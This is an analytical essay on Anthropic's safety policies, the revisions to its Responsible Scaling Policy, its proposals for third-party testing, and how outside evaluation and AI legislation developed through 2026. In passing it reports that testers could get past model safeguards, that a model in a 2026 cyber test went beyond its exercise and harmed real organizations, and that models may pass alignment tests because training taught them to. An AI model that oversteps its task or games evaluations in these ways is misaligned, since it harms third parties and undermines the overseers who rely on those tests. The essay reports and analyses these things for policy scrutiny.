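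Hubinger had told the critics that the RSP now set the limits, so it matters how firm those limits were. Samin's 2025 critique listed several that Anthropic had loosened. The 2023 policy had committed the company to managing its plans and finances so that it could pause training. Samin found that Anthropic had removed this commitment from later versions without announcing it. In October 2024, Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, and acknowledged this only in the notes to a later version. Another forum member thought that Samin had interpreted the evidence uncharitably and hadn't sufficiently considered that leaders sometimes need to change their minds. That is a fair point about motives, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't announce the changes.

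Anthropic went much further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the RSP dropped the idea that the company would pause on its own if it couldn't keep risks low. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, explained his reasons in a personal post. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that within two years its models would reach levels at which the old policy seemed to require protecting them from theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no way to put that protection in place in time without pausing, possibly for years, and he expected some competitors to treat a pause as an opportunity.

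Karnofsky also thought the old policy distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, so there was enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. The evidence might also stay unclear for a long time. Anthropic had adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He feared that if Anthropic paused while the evidence was unclear, people would think it was raising a false alarm.

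Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, risk reports on its models, and a roadmap of safety goals it considers ambitious but achievable, in place of the old commitments. Karnofsky noted that the policy had always allowed for revision, including when other developers hadn't made similar commitments. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that." Anthropic never made a similar concession about the impression that it had promised not to push the frontier.

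His argument that a company shouldn't promise what it can't do is reasonable. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one as it was becoming clear that pausing would. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety." She thought its policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do.

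### The 2026 accusations

In October 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top," according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). He was replying to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, who had asked why anyone should trust the company after someone leaked a draft AI bill it had privately circulated to American lawmakers. By "race to the top," Amodei means that a company building AI responsibly at the frontier raises the standard for others. That fits what he told Patel in 2023, but "always" is hard to reconcile with Gwern's account of a company content to release second-best models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) called Anthropic frustrating and wrote that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

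On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." They accused it of racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also said it used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges." The signatories included safety researchers, Samin among them, and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

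The statement doesn't mention the alleged promise about the frontier. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center's announcement did cite the February revision of the RSP. Anthropic announced that revision and Karnofsky defended it at length, so "quietly" describes it poorly, but the word does fit the earlier changes that Samin found.

Nate Soares, another signatory and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a case that doesn't depend on what Anthropic promised. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he considered the argument that AI companies can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He was unsure whether that could justify building a technology that threatens everyone's life. But he was confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility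 to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make the race necessary.

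## What did the essay on third-party testing propose, and how has it fared?

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, published on March 25, 2024, begins by observing that most government rules for technology cover a single use or industry, while a model like Claude can do thousands of different jobs. Every product built on the model inherits some of its abilities and weaknesses, so rules for particular products can miss a problem in the underlying model.

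Anthropic thought that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) reduced the risk, and noted that other developers were adopting similar policies. But it called testing under these policies "insufficient" because it depends on the decisions of individual private companies. A developer that tests its own model chooses the tests, interprets the results and makes money if the model passes. Its policy also doesn't restrain competitors that have no such policy. Anthropic therefore wanted tests that the public trusts and that apply to everyone building frontier systems, like the safety tests for food, medicine, cars and aircraft. It also feared that a major accident would lead governments to rush out rules that were stifling and ineffective.

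The essay's point about conflicts of interest is strong. Its comparison with other industries is weaker, because car regulators broadly know what a crash test should measure. Anthropic admitted that it wasn't obvious which standards would suit AI, and proposed finding out through trial runs.

### A fast screen, then experts

Anthropic proposed testing in two stages. Companies would first run a fast, automated screen for a wide range of problems. The screen should produce too many false alarms rather than too few, because a dangerous model that passed would get no further scrutiny. If the screen found a possible problem, the model would go through a slower, more thorough test, probably with experts trying to bring out its full abilities.

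As an invented example, suppose that five of 100 models are dangerous, and that the screen catches 95% of dangerous models but also flags 20% of safe ones. On average it would flag about 24 models, of which 4.75 are dangerous and 19 are safe. The experts would examine only about a quarter of the models, and about one in five of those would be dangerous. If the screen's mistakes are independent, there is still a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) that at least one dangerous model gets through.

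Reducing false alarms would save the experts work but let more dangerous models through. A screen that flagged only 5% of safe models and caught 70% of dangerous ones would send the experts about eight models, but would miss one or two of the five dangerous ones. The experts can't correct these misses because they never see those models. They will also make mistakes. If they recognize 80% of the dangerous models that reach them, the original design catches 76% of all dangerous models (0.95 × 0.8).

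Letting companies run the screen is the weak point. Anthropic had suspected that its own tests failed to bring out everything Opus could do, and a company that prompts its model badly in the first stage will get a reassuring result and refer nothing to the experts. Anthropic did want outsiders to audit companies' testing procedures, which would help, but it didn't say how often or what error rate would be acceptable.

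### Who would test, and what would the law require?

Anthropic expected many kinds of testers. Companies could hire contractors, as Anthropic had done with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, or carry out legally required tests on other companies' models, much as accounting firms audit private businesses. Universities could run their own programs. Governments would do a small number of tests themselves, mainly on national security.

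Anthropic wanted testing to start with national security risks. Testers would check whether a model could meaningfully speed up the creation of biological weapons or carry out complex cyberattacks. Some of the knowledge needed for such tests is classified, so only governments can do them properly. Anthropic said it would change how it deployed a model with these abilities, for example by removing them from the widely available version or offering them only to customers whose identity it had checked. It would also make sure the relevant government agencies knew.

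The law would require only a few tests, in areas where companies had poor incentives to regulate themselves and where the safety benefits outweighed the burden. The tests would apply only to the largest systems, and passing them shouldn't cost so much that small companies fall behind. Anthropic called this approach "minimal viable policy." It reasoned that regulation burdens both governments and companies and is hard to remove once passed, so it is better to begin with the least that would work. That makes sense if there is time to add rules later, but it is riskier if models improve faster than legislatures act.

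### What Anthropic had asked for in 2023

Anthropic had asked for more nine months earlier, in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* of June 2023. It submitted the comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the US Department of Commerce, which had asked for input on how to hold AI developers accountable. Anthropic recommended that the government make external red teaming (outsiders' attempts to make a model behave harmfully) "a precondition" for releasing advanced AI systems. It also recommended that developers halt deployment and notify regulators if a model exceeded a risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate. Finally, it wanted developers to register large training runs with their government before starting them. It suggested a registration cutoff of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps counted to measure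 a training run's computation.

Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability*, a public summary of the comment, repeated the calls for mandatory red teaming and for halting deployment. In March 2024, the company wrote only that it expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement "ultimately," and didn't mention halting deployment or registering training runs.

The change is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic also said in its 2023 comment that good external red teaming had to exist before the government could require it. Most people with the necessary skills worked at AI companies. Anthropic had been working since November 2022 with the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, and had found that outside auditors relied heavily on Anthropic's staff. That experience is a reason to develop testers before writing a law, but it doesn't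 explain why Anthropic stopped saying what should happen to a model that fails a test.

The comment was also more specific about what testers need. Anthropic wrote that ordinary customer access isn't enough, because further training can reveal abilities that a model doesn't show at first. It recommended letting auditors train a model through a controlled connection that keeps the model's parameters hidden, and suggested temporarily placing auditors inside companies. Anthropic didn't announce such an arrangement for itself until 2026.

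### Objections

When a large AI company calls for regulation, people may suspect that it wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Anthropic acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. It argued that independent testers reduce this danger because they build expertise outside the large companies, whereas industry groups tend to favor rules that are expensive to follow.

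That reply depends on who pays the testers. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, made this objection to a later Anthropic proposal, predicting that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

Testing also puts a heavier burden on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. If a tester finds a dangerous use of a closed model, the developer can block requests for it or restrict who can use the model. The developer of an open-weight model must build in protection that survives further training by strangers, which is much harder. Anthropic thought that almost all existing models, and perhaps all, were safe to release openly, but that this might change at the frontier. It admitted that it was "not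 an impartial actor" because it sells closed models, and said that legitimate third parties should define the unacceptable misuses. But even an impartial test would find more open-weight models unsafe if it counted safeguards that only closed models can have.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, raised a more basic problem in *AI safety is not a model property*, published earlier that month. They argued that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so most defenses against misuse have to be outside the model, such as in email filters.

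This is a good objection to certifying a model as safe in general, and to judging its effect on elections, which Anthropic also wanted testers to cover, by testing the model alone. It applies less to the national security tests, which measure what a model can do rather than whether it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also supported red teaming by third parties as an early warning of new dangers, so they disagreed with Anthropic mainly about what a test can prove.

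In the same month, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues called for legal protection for independent testers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. AI companies' terms of service often forbid probing that reveals flaws, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to promise not to punish good-faith safety research. Anthropic's essay contains no such promise. The testers it describes are mostly contractors, government agencies and academics that companies have given access, and a company that picks its testers can leave out any it expects to cause trouble.

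The most important unanswered question is what happens when a tester and a developer disagree. The RSP bound Anthropic only to the results of its own tests, and Anthropic didn't promise in the essay to obey an outsider who thought a model was too dangerous to release. A law could settle the question, but until one passed, outsiders could influence developers only by publishing their findings.

### Government tests of later models

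Outside testing became more common within months. The UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June release, then tested an upgraded version with its American counterpart that autumn. Their joint report of November 2024 covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. Both institutes found that known tricks for getting past the safeguards usually worked.

A 2026 test had more serious results. The UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise: retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had turned off the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses in its general-release models and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

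The 21% figure doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the task was hacking and the safeguards were off. But the test revealed a problem beyond whether the model had a dangerous skill. The institute published its findings in August, and in October Anthropic published its own investigation alongside a further report from the institute. This is close to the process Anthropic hoped for in 2024, except that the test did harm. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

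### METR's reviews

METR has gone beyond testing single models to review Anthropic's overall case that its models are safe. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they used internally, which METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

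Later reviews were more critical. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of using AI to automate AI research, and expected the company to revise its report. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

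Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Still, a company's power to veto makes published reviews weaker evidence, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed a more critical one.

Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced better terms for independent evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR would publish its own assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture. It said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

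Outside testers have gained more access, but the public does not see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that the removals mattered, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

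A second November report shows why it matters who makes the final decision. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement but couldn't make Anthropic act on it.

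Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that such an arrangement was close to worthless because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. The later reviews show that METR is willing to criticize Anthropic in public, so the charge that it can't be independent looks too strong, but the objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority still stands.

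Auditors with better access and more authority would still face a measurement problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a test of its intentions because training taught it to pass such tests. Auditors can check whether a company followed its procedures, but they can't yet check with confidence whether those procedures keep people safe. Cotra therefore wanted companies to make the evidence public, which is hard to reconcile with redactions like Anthropic's.

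### From voluntary tests to law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is close to what Anthropic proposed. Companies that sign it, as Anthropic did, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Signing is voluntary but helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

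American state laws require less outside testing. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, including how far third parties were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that no third party was involved. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish their safety practices.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that transparency was no longer enough. Amodei wrote an essay calling for mandatory tests, and the company released a framework, summarized in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Each frontier developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and impose fines tied to a company's worldwide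 revenue. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

The framework filled the main gap in the 2024 essay by specifying who could stop a release, and it kept the essay's concern for small companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) nevertheless predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

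The criticism that followed in October was nearly the opposite. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) examined Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm to the developer. An Anthropic official said the company would revise the part overriding state laws. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but in the reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, he pointed out that the company had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and had argued for a stronger version. The draft is still hard to reconcile with the framework of four months earlier.

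Congress now has three more ambitious proposals, all of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December.

| Proposal | Who would test | How the government could stop a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block it | Remain |
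| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers would need approval first | Remain |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | The regulator could block it, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Remain |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Independent evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department would need a court order | Overridden for frontier AI |

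None of these is law. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, already included independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Meanwhile, the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Anthropic and other companies had already pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

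Much of the testing ecosystem that Anthropic described in 2024 now exists. Government institutes test frontier models for national security risks, nonprofits and private firms also evaluate them, and several developers have given outsiders access to their internal systems. The United States still lacks the common standards and the small set of legally required tests that the essay proposed, and no country has adopted the two-stage design for the whole industry. Companies still decide most of what American testers may see and publish.
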